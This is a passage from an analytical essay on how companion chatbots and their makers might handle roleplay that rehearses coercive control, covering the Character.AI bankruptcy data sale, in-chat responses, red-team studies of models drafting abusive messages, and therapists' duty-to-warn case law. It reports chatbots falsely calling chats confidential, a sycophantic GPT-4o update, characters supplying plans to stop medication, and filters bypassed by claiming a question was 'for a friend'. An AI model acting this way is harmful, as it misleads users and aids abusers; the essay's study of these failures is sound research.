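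Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says chats are moving with the platform so users can keep their accounts and characters, and that the accounts and data of under-18s are excluded. This reasonably answers part of the objection, since many users would be upset to lose a companion's memory. The company also says the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, but a press release statement is much weaker than a condition in a court order.

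As of 5 December 2026, the court has not approved the sale. It has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company hopes to complete the sale by the end of the month. The court has also ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

In an American bankruptcy, a judge can approve a transfer of data even if the company promised not to sell it, after appointing an ombudsman, weighing the circumstances and finding that nobody has shown a breach of other laws. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri dealt with a similar dispute over genetic data in *23andMe Holding Co., et al* (2025). The ombudsman's recommendations included asking customers to opt in, and several states objected. The court approved the sale to a non-profit led by the company's co-founder.

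### Would technical limits help?

A company could run the detector on the user's phone, so that the score never reached its servers. But most companion apps generate their replies on company servers, so the company would receive the chat anyway. The score would be safer from a hacker or a future buyer of the company, but it would be on a device that an abusive partner might search.

Deleting chats sooner leaves a company with less data to lose or sell. If it deleted them after 30 days, it could still connect a rule that a user set for a partner on Monday with a punishment on Friday, but not a rule from March with a punishment in May. It could keep a running count of warning signs and delete the text, but then neither a reviewer nor the user could check whether the signs came from a novel. Courts can also override a deletion policy. In May 2025, a US court hearing copyright claims by news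 publishers ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order applied to new chats until September.

Narrow triggers would protect more people's privacy. The company could let staff open a conversation only when a user described serious violence, or a plan for it, against a real person and outside fiction. If one user in 10,000 did this, staff would read the chats of 1,000 people on the app with ten million users, instead of 650,000. The fictional girlfriend in conversation A would not trigger a review, and the survivor in conversation D usually wouldn't either. Software would still process every message, but it could discard the result if the message didn't meet the test. The company would have to give up on detecting rehearsal, which is a small loss while nobody knows whether rehearsal predicts abuse.

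Outside auditors could check who had opened chats, whether they had a valid reason, and whether the detector flagged some groups more than others. They could do some of this with invented conversations, which would avoid giving another group access to real ones. An audit can reveal misuse, but it can't undo the loss of privacy or constrain a buyer who cancels the next audit.

Users need notice of monitoring because they can't decide what to disclose if they don't know who may read it. But a clear warning will also put off some survivors and help careful abusers. A sentence in the privacy policy isn't enough if the characters contradict it. When users asked a Character.AI chatbot whether their conversations were private, it called itself "a safe, confidential space", according to the filing that Smalley describes. Another, posing as a therapist, told testers that "anything you share here stays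 just between you and me", as Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*. A company that monitors chats would have to train every character, including those its users wrote, to answer questions about privacy truthfully.

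## How a chatbot can respond within the conversation

Even a company that never scores accounts for risk has to decide how its chatbot will reply when a user threatens a character. The chatbot can continue the story, have the character object, pause to ask a question, challenge the user, refuse a request or suggest a helpline. None of these responses passes information about the user to anyone else, so the company can act on weaker evidence than it would need for a report. But a mistaken reply can still insult a survivor of abuse or give a man a controlling message that he then sends to his wife.

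### Carrying on with the story

Continuing the scene is the right response to most dark fiction, and a chatbot can do it without knowing anything about the user. Novelists and adults who enjoy consensual stories about dominance need chatbots to respond this way. Chub AI, the character repository, takes this approach to nearly everything. McGlynn and colleagues quote its policy, "Abuse the bots, not each other", and report that it moderates what users say to characters as little as possible.

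But the chatbot still has to write the character's next line. In conversation A, where a man punishes an invented girlfriend for breaking his rules, the story could continue with her apologising, arguing or ringing her sister. Training tends to favour the apology. Replika has acknowledged that its model can become too agreeable when users upvote replies that agree with them. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model gave too much weight to users' feedback. The model began to validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions, and OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. A company that wants less submissive characters may therefore have to change what it rewards in training as well as its written rules.

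### Letting the character object or leave

The girlfriend in conversation A could say that she will see anyone she likes, or she could end the relationship. The chatbot can write this from the scene alone, without having to understand the man. Either response stays within the fiction, so a novelist would get a more independent character instead of a lecture. Either one also removes her reliable apology, which is the main reason to think the roleplay might teach control. Nobody has tested whether such responses make users treat their partners better.

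The man may enjoy the character's objection as part of the game, as happens in some roleplays of rape. He can also edit her description, or start again with a new girlfriend as soon as the old one leaves. If the company makes the departure permanent, a lonely user could lose a companion he depends on because the software wrongly flagged a story.

A chatbot's objections also tend to weaken over a long chat. McGlynn and colleagues report that Replika trained its model to "stand up for itself", but the company said this worked "reasonably well in short contexts". In tests for Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026), companion characters at first discouraged stopping medication, but two later supplied plans for coming off antidepressants, and one told the user to follow its advice instead of the doctor's. A character that objects to a curfew could likewise apologise for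 objecting a few days later, so companies need to test whether objections last over weeks of conversation.

In conversation B, the character has the name and workplace of the man's former partner. If she leaves him, the scene may repeat the real separation, and nobody knows whether that would help him accept it or make him angrier. In conversation D, a survivor plays her former husband and has the character play her old role. A character who walks out might say exactly what the survivor never dared to say, but might also take control of the scene away from her, so the survivor should be able to rewrite the reply.

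### Stepping out of the story to ask

The chatbot can pause the roleplay and ask a question in its own voice. It needs some reason to interrupt, such as weeks of rules and punishments or a detail that seems to come from real life. Conversation B has both, so the chatbot could ask the user whether the character is someone he knows. That is the most direct way to find out whether he borrowed the name or is writing about a real woman.

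How the chatbot words a question matters because it doesn't know who is typing. "Are you hurting someone?" would accuse the survivor in conversation D of what her husband did to her. "Is any of this based on something that really happened?" would work for her, for the man in conversation B and for a novelist. She could still decline to answer.

A man with something to hide can lie when the chatbot asks whether the woman in the scene is real, and he can learn from the question which details to leave out next time. If the chatbot asks too often, users will dismiss the question without reading it, as they do with cookie notices. If a man answers honestly that the woman is real and that he waits outside her office, the chatbot needs a better response than resuming the scene, and the company has a sensitive disclosure on its servers.

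### Challenging the user

A challenge is more intrusive than a question because it makes a judgement. For example, the chatbot might tell a user that deciding whom a partner may see is controlling. McGlynn and colleagues argue that companies should require models to challenge statements that normalise violence against women, even when the statements break no rule. A companion chatbot speaks as a trusted friend, so its agreement or silence can make contempt for women seem reasonable.

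McGlynn and colleagues found no published requirement of this kind at Replika or OpenAI. Replika prefers to leave "room for dialogue instead of outright dismissing" hateful remarks. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for model behavior, models should support users' thinking "without attempting to influence or constrain their conclusions". McGlynn and colleagues worry that a model following this rule would stay silent when a user expresses contempt for women.

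Their case is strongest when a man states an opinion as his own. If he writes, outside any story, that a wife who goes out without permission deserves to be punished, the chatbot can disagree without knowing whether he is married. The case is weaker for fiction. If the chatbot lectures a novelist in every chapter about a violent husband in the book, the novelist will learn only that it can't recognise fiction. In conversation D, the chatbot would be lecturing a survivor as if she were her abuser. Within a story, it is usually better for the chatbot to object through a character.

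Another objection is that users who dislike criticism will leave for other apps, as some Replika users did over an earlier restriction. A company can't prevent this, but a man's partner gains nothing if he stays with an app that flatters him. Some users will also stay and hear the criticism because switching apps is a nuisance. The men who leave may be the ones most attached to the roleplay, so a company shouldn't treat a fall in abusive chats as proof that its users have changed.

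Challenging users could also take away a place to practise behaving better. A man who knows he reacts badly to "no" might ask a character to refuse him so he can learn to accept it. He will get it wrong at first, and a chatbot that ends the session at his first angry message stops the exercise just when he needs it. This is a good argument against ending conversations automatically, but a weaker one against challenging users, because the chatbot could tell him that his reply sounded like a threat and let him try again.

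Companies could do some of what McGlynn and colleagues want without having chatbots lecture users. Andrew McStay, who is helping to write an industry standard for companion AI, told them he hopes it will discourage developers from reinforcing "submissive roles, or unbalanced relational dynamics". A company could do much of this by changing how its ready-made characters behave. There is no good evidence yet that a chatbot's criticism changes how a controlling man treats his partner.

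### Refusing help aimed at a real person

In conversation C, a man asks for a message that will make his wife share her phone's location. Here the chatbot has to judge the request, because she will receive what it writes. His question makes it clear that she is a real person, but the chatbot also needs to know whether he is asking her or pressuring her, which is less clear.

Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) tested more openly abusive requests of this type in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*. They asked six models to write a short message to a woman justifying the user's tracking, threats, persistent sexual harassment or abuse of intimate images against her. The prompts varied her relationship to the user, whether she had ever consented and how strongly she had resisted, from showing discomfort to blocking or reporting him. Each model received 1,600 prompts in December 2025.

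Mistral Small refused none of the prompts, and DeepSeek Chat, Qwen 3 Next and Gemini 3 Flash each refused fewer than 1%. ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.6%. The researchers counted a reply as a failure if it warned the user but still wrote the justification, since the user could delete the warning and send the rest. Most of Claude's 54 failures were of this kind.

The two stricter models failed more often when the woman was a partner. ChatGPT wrote the justification for 15.3% of prompts about a wife or live-in partner and 3.4% of those about a stranger. Claude did so for 30 of 320 prompts about a partner and one of 320 about a stranger. The researchers then took 300 prompts and changed only the description of the woman, for example from "a stranger" to "my wife". ChatGPT failed 4.4 times as often when she was a partner, and Claude 10.8 times as often. The researchers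 had chosen many prompts of the kinds that had already caused failures, so these ratios don't apply to all requests, but they show that the description itself made a difference.

Claude was weakest on tracking, where it failed on about 9% of prompts, compared with less than 2% for each of the other behaviours. One possible reason is that couples often share their locations by agreement, so a model's training data contains many innocent messages about it between husbands and wives. Claude failed on 29 prompts in which the woman had only hinted at discomfort, but on one in which she had taken defensive action. The man in conversation C doesn't mention any resistance from his wife, so his request would probably be harder still to recognise.

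All six models refused nearly every request when the prompt began with a note that it was being assessed under the EU's directive on violence against women. A company could add such a note to every conversation, but the researchers tested only abusive requests, so nobody knows how many harmless ones it would also block. Criticising a bad reply had no lasting effect. ChatGPT and Claude always acknowledged the harm in that conversation, but at least 96% of the prompts that had got bad replies got them again in a new one. Models released since then may do better.

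Other tests also found large differences between models. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, asked the ten largest chatbots for help planning violent attacks. According to slides published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), eight helped in more than half of the tests. Claude did best, refusing once it had detected violent intent. The slides also report that users easily got past safety filters by saying that a question was for a friend or a presentation. Refuge, a British charity for survivors of domestic abuse, asked chatbots how to stalk someone without the person knowing. Emma Pickering of Refuge says in CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that they gave harmful information and, without being asked, suggested further ways to avoid being traced. These examples don't establish a failure rate, but they show that chatbots don't always refuse, even when users state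 their intent openly.

For conversation C, a flat refusal would probably be excessive. The chatbot could decline to write something meant to make the user's wife agree, and offer to draft an open question that she can answer with "no". That would work well for an ordinary couple, but not if she has learned that he punishes her for saying no, because she would then take even a polite question as an order. The chatbot could ask whether she has refused before, but it couldn't verify his answer.

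### When the user is the victim

The wife in conversation C might also turn to a chatbot. The same three researchers, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), tested nearly this situation in *Same violence, different answer*. They wrote a request from a woman whose boyfriend is upset that she refused to let him see her location. She asks for help with a letter that apologises, accepts all the blame and promises to do as he says. They sent versions of the request to seven models in nine languages in June and July 2026 and collected 3,528 replies.

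GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter in any language. The table shows the average results for the other five models: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3.6 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A reply got one recognition point for describing the boyfriend's behaviour as control, one for telling the woman she was not at fault and one for treating the decision as hers.

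| Language | Did not write the letter | Average recognition score (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 76% | 2.18 |
| English | 70% | 1.96 |
| Catalan | 61% | 2.34 |
| Russian | 55% | 2.31 |
| French | 52% | 2.30 |
| Arabic | 50% | 1.75 |
| Spanish | 47% | 2.21 |
| Hindi | 36% | 1.80 |
| Chinese | 20% | 1.76 |

Chinese has far more training text than Catalan or Hebrew, so a shortage of training text can't explain this pattern. The results depended heavily on the model. DeepSeek declined to write the letter in 84% of its English replies and 2% of its Chinese ones. Mistral, a French model, declined in 13% of its French replies. A company that tests its safeguards only in English could therefore miss most of their failures.

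Refusing to write the letter and recognising the control were separate skills. Llama declined to write the letter in 82% of its replies but scored only 0.76 for recognition, so it often refused the woman without telling her what was wrong. Gemini wrote a letter agreeing to the tracking in 88% of its replies, yet scored 2.36 for recognition. In one reply it called the boyfriend's argument manipulation and then drafted a letter in which she gave in to it, and he would see only the letter.

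How often the models refused also depended on the boyfriend's excuse. The five models declined in 67% of replies when he said he wanted to protect her, and in 45% when he mentioned only love or said a previous girlfriend had cheated on him. Refusals rose from 48% to 56% when he was too upset to eat or sleep, although one might expect a sycophantic model to give in more readily.

The researchers treat not writing the letter as the protective response, but it may not always be. A woman who lives with a frightening man may know that an apology is the safest thing to give him tonight. If the chatbot refuses, she has to write it herself or face his anger. The researchers also counted a reply as protective if it postponed the decision or drafted a letter that kept her boundary, so a protective reply can still offer her some help. The chatbot could ask whether she is afraid of what he will do if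 she says no. The study covered only the first reply, so it can't show how the models would have handled her answer.

A chatbot that recognises a victim can still give her bad advice. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026), a study led from New York University, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two chatbots built for victims of partner abuse, Ruth and Aimee. The questions, many of them from Reddit and Quora, were about partners who spy on or harass people through phones, other devices and accounts. Experts checked 268 answers for accuracy, completeness and safety.

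Most of the answers (86%) had at least one fault, but the standard was strict, since leaving out one useful step counted as a fault. Most answers were at least partly complete. The safety results are more worrying. The experts rated 54% of GPT-4o's answers unsafe, the lowest share among the four chatbots, and 74% of Aimee's. The chatbots often failed to warn that changing a device or account could make an abuser escalate, or that a victim should avoid alerting him while she collects evidence. Some advice was useless, such as changing passwords after a former partner had posted an intimate video.

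Prakash and colleagues had told the two general models that the user was a victim and that her safety came first, because simpler prompts had often produced answers that ignored her safety. A woman who typed only her question might have received worse advice. The team also surveyed 114 survivors about the answers, and some found them "overwhelmingly long" or hard to follow. All four chatbots could also help abusers, and Ruth and Aimee answered about two-thirds of the questions that seemed to come from abusers. The models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer technical mistakes. Still, a company shouldn't assume that a chatbot is safe for survivors just because it was designed for them.

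### Signposting a service

Signposting means giving the user a service's contact details without passing on any information about the user. In the UK, the Respect Phoneline takes calls from people who are worried about their own behaviour towards a partner. *Identifying, assessing and responding to perpetration of domestic abuse*, a guide for mental health professionals, describes the phoneline's support as honest and non-judgemental. Phoneline staff also direct callers to local behaviour-change programmes, though availability varies by area.

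Which service a chatbot should suggest depends on the kind of help the user wants and the country they are in. The Respect Phoneline could suit the man in conversation B if he says his anger frightens him. Suggesting it to the woman in conversation D would insult her, and she might want a service for survivors. The man in conversation A may need neither service.

Wrong referrals also take up busy charities' time. Refuge told McGlynn and colleagues that its services face growing demand partly because chatbots direct people to them, "often erroneously". McGlynn and colleagues don't say how many such referrals there are. A company could prevent some of them by asking the charity whom it helps before listing its number. It could also offer two choices, one for people worried about how they treat a partner and one for people worried about how a partner treats them, so that the chatbot doesn't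 have to guess. Because an abuser may read the chat, the chatbot should ask a possible victim before showing a number.

### Whether interruption changes behaviour

The best evidence on interruptions comes from an older trial on a different problem. From February 2021, people in the UK who searched Pornhub for terms that suggested child sexual abuse saw a warning that such material is illegal. In March 2022 the site added a simple chatbot with prewritten replies, which offered them Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) studied the results up to August 2023.

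Searches of this kind fell from 0.101% of all UK searches on the site in July 2021, when it showed only the warning, to 0.080% in July 2022, when it also used the chatbot. The share rose to 0.088% when the site switched off the chatbot in July 2023. These changes are consistent with a modest effect from the chatbot, but other things may have changed over those two years. In August 2023, after the chatbot returned, the share was no different from that in the first period with only the warning.

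Almost 82% of browsing sessions with at least one warning had only one. Scanlan and colleagues suggest that the warning led many of these users to stop. But some of the search terms were ambiguous, and a person who used one by accident would probably not have repeated it anyway. The researchers had no data from before the warning began, couldn't count individuals and don't know whether people went to other sites.

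Very few people accepted the offer of help. The site displayed the chatbot about 2.8 million times, which led to 1,656 requests for information, 490 visits to the helpline's website and at least 68 calls or chats from 46 people, or roughly one contact for every 41,000 displays. At the same rate, a companion app that showed a helpline once to each of the 650,000 users flagged in the earlier example would produce about 16 contacts. A companion app with a history of conversations with each user might persuade more of them, and a single call could matter a great deal. The researchers recommended letting the chatbot transfer people directly to helpline staff.

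The trial is only a rough guide to coercive control. Searching for images of child abuse is plainly wrong, while setting rules for an invented girlfriend is legal. The site in the trial could also see whether a user searched for them again in the same session, but a companion company can't see whether a man has stopped setting rules for his wife.

A man who does ring a helpline may join a programme for abusive partners. These are usually group sessions that try to change how men think about and treat women. The evidence that they work is mixed. *The Impact of Trauma and Substance Use on Emotion Regulation* (2025) describes a review in which three of four randomised trials found less partner violence afterwards, and a meta-analysis in which reoffending fell according to police reports but not significantly according to victims. Some men may have learned to avoid the police, or the studies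 using victims' reports may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. For coercive control, victims' reports are the better measure, because police rarely see the rules a man imposes on his partner from day to day.

*Up2U* (Cole, Oliver and colleagues, 2025) found "widespread disagreement" among specialists about what a good programme for perpetrators looks like, and concluded from interviews and workshops that programmes need skilled staff, support for victims and content fitted to each man. *Emotional skills and health assessment in interventions for intimate partner violence perpetrators* (Mora-Pelegrín, Aranda and Montes-Berges, 2025) found 15 randomised trials of programmes that teach emotional skills that met its criteria in 24 years of publications. *Randomised pilot and feasibility trial of a group intervention* (Cramer, Gaunt and colleagues, 2024) reports a further trial with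 men who had abused women, but a pilot mainly tests whether a larger study is practical.

Many men in these programmes attend because a court has ordered them to. A chatbot can only suggest attending, so trials of voluntary programmes are more relevant. *Unlocking participation* (2026) describes one such trial in the UK, REPROVIDE, for men over 21. Each man had to admit to some abusive behaviour towards a partner or former partner. Staff assessed the men's risk before they joined and excluded some of the more dangerous ones. A chatbot that recommends such a programme would therefore be most useful to men who already accept they have a problem. The man in conversation C hasn't accepted this, and may believe he is only keeping his wife safe.

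## When therapists must warn or protect others

A therapist who believes that a patient is going to attack his partner may have to do more than challenge him or recommend a programme. In most US states, therapists have a legal "duty to protect", which requires them to take reasonable steps when a patient seriously endangers someone else. Those steps may include a warning. People disagree about whether the duty should extend to AI companies. Judges developed it for people who treat patients face to face, and they have argued for fifty years about how much danger justifies breaking a confidence.

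### The Tarasoff case

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a girl when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. She had never been his partner. According to the court that heard his criminal appeal, Poddar had taken a New Year's Eve kiss as the start of a serious relationship, and she had told him she wasn't interested.

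Moore and two psychiatrists decided that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation, and Moore asked the campus police to help. Officers detained Poddar, but he seemed rational to them and they let him go when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return Moore's letter, ordered the destruction of Moore's notes and told staff to take no further steps to detain Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share a flat with him near her home, and on 27 October he killed her.

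Her parents sued the therapists, the police and the university, but a trial judge dismissed the case. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), a majority of the Supreme Court of California ruled that the parents could sue the therapists for failing to protect her. The judges assumed that the parents' account was true, as courts do at that stage, so they never decided whether anyone had been negligent.

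The main obstacle was an old rule that nobody has to control another person's conduct or warn the people it endangers. Courts made an exception when the defendant had a "special relationship" with either the dangerous person or the victim. Moore had never met Tarasoff, but Poddar was his patient, and the majority held that this was enough. It compared the case with rulings that doctors must warn a patient's family about a contagious disease. It also relied on a case in which a government agency placed a mental patient on a farm without telling the farmer about the patient's history. The patient borrowed a car, drove to his wife's home and killed her. The campus police had held Poddar and let him go, but they owed Tarasoff no duty because they had no such relationship with either of them.

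The American Psychiatric Association argued that therapists can't predict violence and are wrong more often than right. The majority replied that a therapist needs only the skill that members of the profession ordinarily have, and that Poddar's therapists had predicted the killing. They also thought that a mistaken warning does much less harm than mistakenly locking somebody up, and they accepted some unnecessary warnings because others might save lives.

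The majority summed up its position on confidentiality in a much-quoted line: "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." The majority accepted that patients often voice threats in therapy and rarely carry them out, so a therapist should not routinely reveal them. Any disclosure must be discreet and limited to what is necessary to avert the danger. California's rules of evidence already lifted confidentiality when a patient was dangerous and disclosure was needed to prevent harm.

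The duty requires a therapist to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim when the therapist concludes that a patient is seriously dangerous, or when a competent therapist would have. Depending on the case, the therapist might warn her, tell someone who will warn her, notify the police or do something else.

Justice Stanley Mosk agreed that the parents could sue, but only because Poddar's therapists had actually predicted violence. He objected to holding therapists liable for failing to make predictions they should have made, which he wrote would lead the court into "the wonderland of clairvoyance".

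Justice William Clark dissented altogether, predicting that the new duty would cause a net increase in violence. He argued that without a promise of secrecy, some violent people would never seek treatment, others would withhold important information, and patients would stop trusting therapists who reported them. He also argued that therapists who feared being sued would warn too often or commit too many patients to hospital. He cited a study of 989 patients whom psychiatrists had called too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital. In the year after a court decision forced their transfer to ordinary hospitals, only seven committed or threatened acts serious enough to send them back.

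### Who counts as a victim

Four years later the court limited the duty to victims identifiable in advance. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county had released a teenage offender, James, into his mother's care, although it knew he had said he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood. Within a day he murdered a boy who lived a few doors away. The majority held that the county had no duty to warn anyone, because James had not threatened a particular child. They thought general warnings about every potentially violent offender on release would be so numerous that people would ignore them.

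The majority also quoted a law student's example of the base-rate problem. If one person in a thousand will kill, a test that is 95% accurate would pick out about 53 harmless people for every killer. Justice Mathew Tobriner, who had written the *Tarasoff* opinion, pointed out in dissent that the student was arguing against detaining people, and that warning James's mother would have detained nobody but might have led her to keep him away from small children.

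A partner is much easier to identify than a child somewhere in the neighbourhood, even if the patient never threatens her. The Ninth Circuit's *Jablonski v. United States* (1983) concerned Phillip Jablonski, who lived with Melinda Kimball and her young daughter. In July 1978 he threatened Kimball's mother with a sharp object and apparently tried to rape her. He then agreed to see a psychiatrist at a veterans' hospital. The police phoned the hospital about his criminal record, but the doctor who took the call never passed the information on. Jablonski told his psychiatrist that he had spent five years in prison for raping his wife and had been treated elsewhere, but wouldn't say where. The psychiatrist thought he was potentially dangerous but sent him home without looking for his old records.

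Those records said that Jablonski had tried to kill his former wife many times. Kimball told two of the hospital's doctors that she was uneasy or afraid. One suggested she leave him while he was being assessed, and the other suggested she consider staying away from him. She moved out, but four days later she went back to his flat, apparently to collect nappies, and he killed her.

Jablonski had not threatened Kimball or any other specific person in front of his doctors. The appeal court still agreed that she was a foreseeable victim, because his history and his attack on her mother showed that he was violent towards women close to him. It also agreed that the doctors' advice had been too vague to be an adequate warning. Kimball already knew that she was afraid of him, but the hospital could have told her that he had repeatedly tried to kill the last woman he lived with.

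In *Hedlund v. Superior Court* (1983), the Supreme Court of California extended the duty to a victim's child. LaNita Wilson and Stephen Wilson were patients of the same psychologists, and according to her complaint, he had told them he intended to injure her seriously. They didn't warn her. He shot her while her two-year-old son sat beside her, and she saved the boy by throwing herself over him. The court held that the son could sue for his psychological injuries, because anyone could have foreseen that a small child would be near his mother.

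A fantasy about hurting a partner doesn't necessarily create a duty. Dwayne White, a patient in a Washington, D.C. hospital, had killed a police officer and been acquitted by reason of insanity. In June 1979 he told his psychologist about a fantasy in which he harmed his wife, Genoa, with a gun. They discussed it several times, and the psychologist decided it was not a threat. White called it a fantasy and wasn't afraid of acting on it, he had never been known to assault a woman, and he had not been violent for months. That December he left the hospital grounds without permission and stabbed his wife 55 times with scissors, but she survived.

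In *White v. United States* (1986), the D.C. Circuit held that the psychologist had not needed to warn White's wife. The court asked whether the psychologist had judged his fantasy as a competent professional would, and another expert had testified that she had. She turned out to be terribly wrong about White, but that did not make her negligent. The hospital was negligent for a different reason, because a court had ordered it to keep White on its grounds and it had let him wander off. The case is the closest of these to abusive roleplay, but the psychologist, unlike someone reading a chat log, had seen White every week since 1977 and could ask him what the fantasy meant to him.

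### California's statute

Therapists lobbied against having to predict violence, and in 1985 California's legislature limited their liability. Under the California Civil Code's *Section 43.92* (2022), nobody can sue a psychotherapist for failing to predict a patient's violence or protect someone from it unless the patient has communicated "a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim or victims". The therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Since 2013 the section has referred only to a duty to protect, and no longer to a duty to warn.

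If the statute had been in force when Kimball died, its requirement of a communicated threat would probably have defeated the claim over the death. The California Court of Appeal's *Calderon v. Glick* (2005) shows how strict the requirement is. A suicidal man shot dead three members of his former girlfriend's family and wounded two others. He had been seeing psychotherapists but had not told them of any threat against her or her family, so the survivors could not recover damages from the psychotherapists.

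In *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), the California Court of Appeal decided that a threat relayed by a patient's relative can create a therapist's duty to warn or protect. Geno Colello, a former police officer, was in despair because his former girlfriend was seeing another man, Keith Ewing. In June 2001 he told his father that he was thinking of harming Ewing. His father called Colello's therapist, David Goldstein, who arranged for Colello to enter a psychiatric hospital that evening. A hospital psychiatrist discharged him the next day, although Goldstein objected. Nobody warned Ewing, and the day after the discharge, Colello killed him and then himself.

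The trial judge dismissed the parents' claim because Colello had not made the threat to Goldstein himself. The appeal court disagreed, holding that a message from a close relative counts if it is meant to help with the patient's treatment. Goldstein had taken the father's call seriously enough to get Colello into hospital, and the judges saw no reason why the same call should be irrelevant to Ewing's safety. But they did not decide whether Goldstein should have warned Ewing. A trial would have to determine whether Goldstein believed Colello posed a serious risk of "grave bodily injury" to Ewing.

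The following year, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 733* (2005) proposed to limit the duty to threats from "the patient himself or herself". The legislature later amended the statute in other ways but left the ruling on relatives in place, according to the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (2008).

### Wider and narrower rules elsewhere

In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Lior (2026) counts 29 states with a mandatory duty to warn or protect and 17 with a permissive one, which allows therapists to disclose a threat but doesn't require it. The other four have recognised neither. In ten states the duty comes from court decisions rather than a statute, so therapists there have to work out its limits from cases like the ones above.

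Washington State imposes one of the widest duties. *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016) concerned a psychiatrist who had treated Jan DeMeerleer as an outpatient for about nine years. DeMeerleer had talked at times about suicide and about killing people, but he had never named his former fiancée, Rebecca Schiering, or her children as targets. In 2010, after the relationship ended, he killed Schiering and one of her sons, attacked another son and then killed himself. The state Supreme Court held that a psychiatrist must take reasonable care to protect any foreseeable victim of a patient, and it left a jury to decide whether the family had been foreseeable victims. The facts are close to those of *Calderon*, in which the family lost because the gunman had communicated no threat.

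A duty this wide can cover danger to a former partner before the patient says anything about killing her. It also leaves the therapist less certain about when to act. After a killing, the patient's jealousy and recent separation will look like obvious warnings. But most patients who are jealous after a separation don't kill anyone, and the therapist had to judge this patient without knowing what he would do.

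The Supreme Court of Canada set a higher threshold in *Smith v. Jones* (1999). A man accused of a violent sexual assault told a psychiatrist hired by his own lawyer about a detailed plan to kidnap, rape and kill sex workers in one district of Vancouver. The psychiatrist asked the courts for permission to reveal the plan, and the judges allowed it, although conversations with an expert hired by the defence normally have some of the strongest protection in law. They considered whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the likely harm was death or serious injury, and whether the danger was imminent.

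The Canadian judges used "imminent" to mean that the threat must create a sense of urgency, even if the attack isn't due within hours. They also accepted that serious psychological harm can count as serious bodily harm, which could matter for coercive control. The ruling permits disclosure, but the court didn't decide whether the psychiatrist would have been at fault for keeping quiet.

English law also mostly permits therapists to disclose rather than requiring them to. In *W v Egdell* (1990), the Court of Appeal decided that a psychiatrist had been entitled to send the authorities his report on a man who had shot five people dead, even though the man objected. English courts have never adopted a general duty like the one in *Tarasoff*. A therapist in London who hears about conduct that would be an offence under section 76 may therefore be legally justified in disclosing it, but usually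 has no duty to warn the victim.

### Did the duty save lives?

The *Tarasoff* majority dismissed as speculative the fear that patients would avoid therapy. They noted that an earlier ruling on disclosure had prompted similar warnings but had done no visible harm. Clark had some support from a survey in which five out of seven people said they would tell a psychiatrist less without a promise of confidentiality. But people's predictions about what they would reveal are a poor guide to how many would forgo treatment.

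A survey described in *Duty to Warn/Protect in Clinical Practice* (1987) found that California psychotherapists tried to assess patients' potential for violence and warned more potential victims after the *Tarasoff* decisions. The increase in warnings doesn't show that fewer people were attacked.

The best-known attempt to measure how these duties affect homicide is *Doing Their Duty*, by the economist Griffin Edwards (2014). States adopted their duties in different years and forms, so Edwards could compare changes in homicide rates in states that had adopted one with changes elsewhere. His fixed-effects model removes lasting differences between states, such as one state always having more murders than another. He found that a mandatory duty raised the homicide rate by 0.4, or 5%. He suggests that patients may go without treatment that would have prevented violence. In an earlier draft, he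 also suggested that therapists might avoid the most dangerous patients.

If Edwards is right, Clark's prediction was correct and the duty has led to many deaths. An increase of 0.4 killings per 100,000 people would mean 40 more killings every year in a state with ten million residents. Edwards reports that the result remained when he changed the model and that it passed falsification tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one.

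The size of the effect is a reason to doubt it. A 5% rise means about one in every 21 killings in those states would not have happened without the duty. The psychiatric researcher Jeffrey Swanson has estimated that serious mental illness accounts for about 4% of violence in the United States. Patients without a serious mental illness can kill too, but it is hard to see how a rule that few patients have heard of could cause more killings than all serious mental illness. The estimate has also changed. *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* (2010), a blog post by an opponent of the duty, reproduced part of the January 2010 draft under a headline giving nearly twice the published figure.

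Timing could explain some of the result. Many states adopted a duty in the 1980s and 1990s, when crack cocaine was driving up murder rates in some places sooner and more sharply than in others. A fixed-effects model removes permanent differences between states but can't by itself remove the effect of a local crime wave that coincided with a new law. Overall homicide rates also don't show whether the killers were patients, had avoided therapy because of the law, or killed a partner or a stranger.

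The study is therefore weak evidence that the duty causes killings, but it is a good reason not to assume that the duty prevents them, because a large benefit should have shifted the estimate toward fewer killings. The study is also more relevant to mandatory duties than to disclosure in general, because a therapist who is allowed but not required to disclose a threat has less reason to avoid difficult patients or report doubtful threats.

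### Coercive control without a threat

The victim of coercive control is usually easy to identify, because she is the patient's wife or girlfriend. But the therapist's duty is to protect people from physical violence, and coercive control may involve none. A man could describe, week after week, conduct that meets every element of the English offence without giving his therapist a legal duty to warn his wife.

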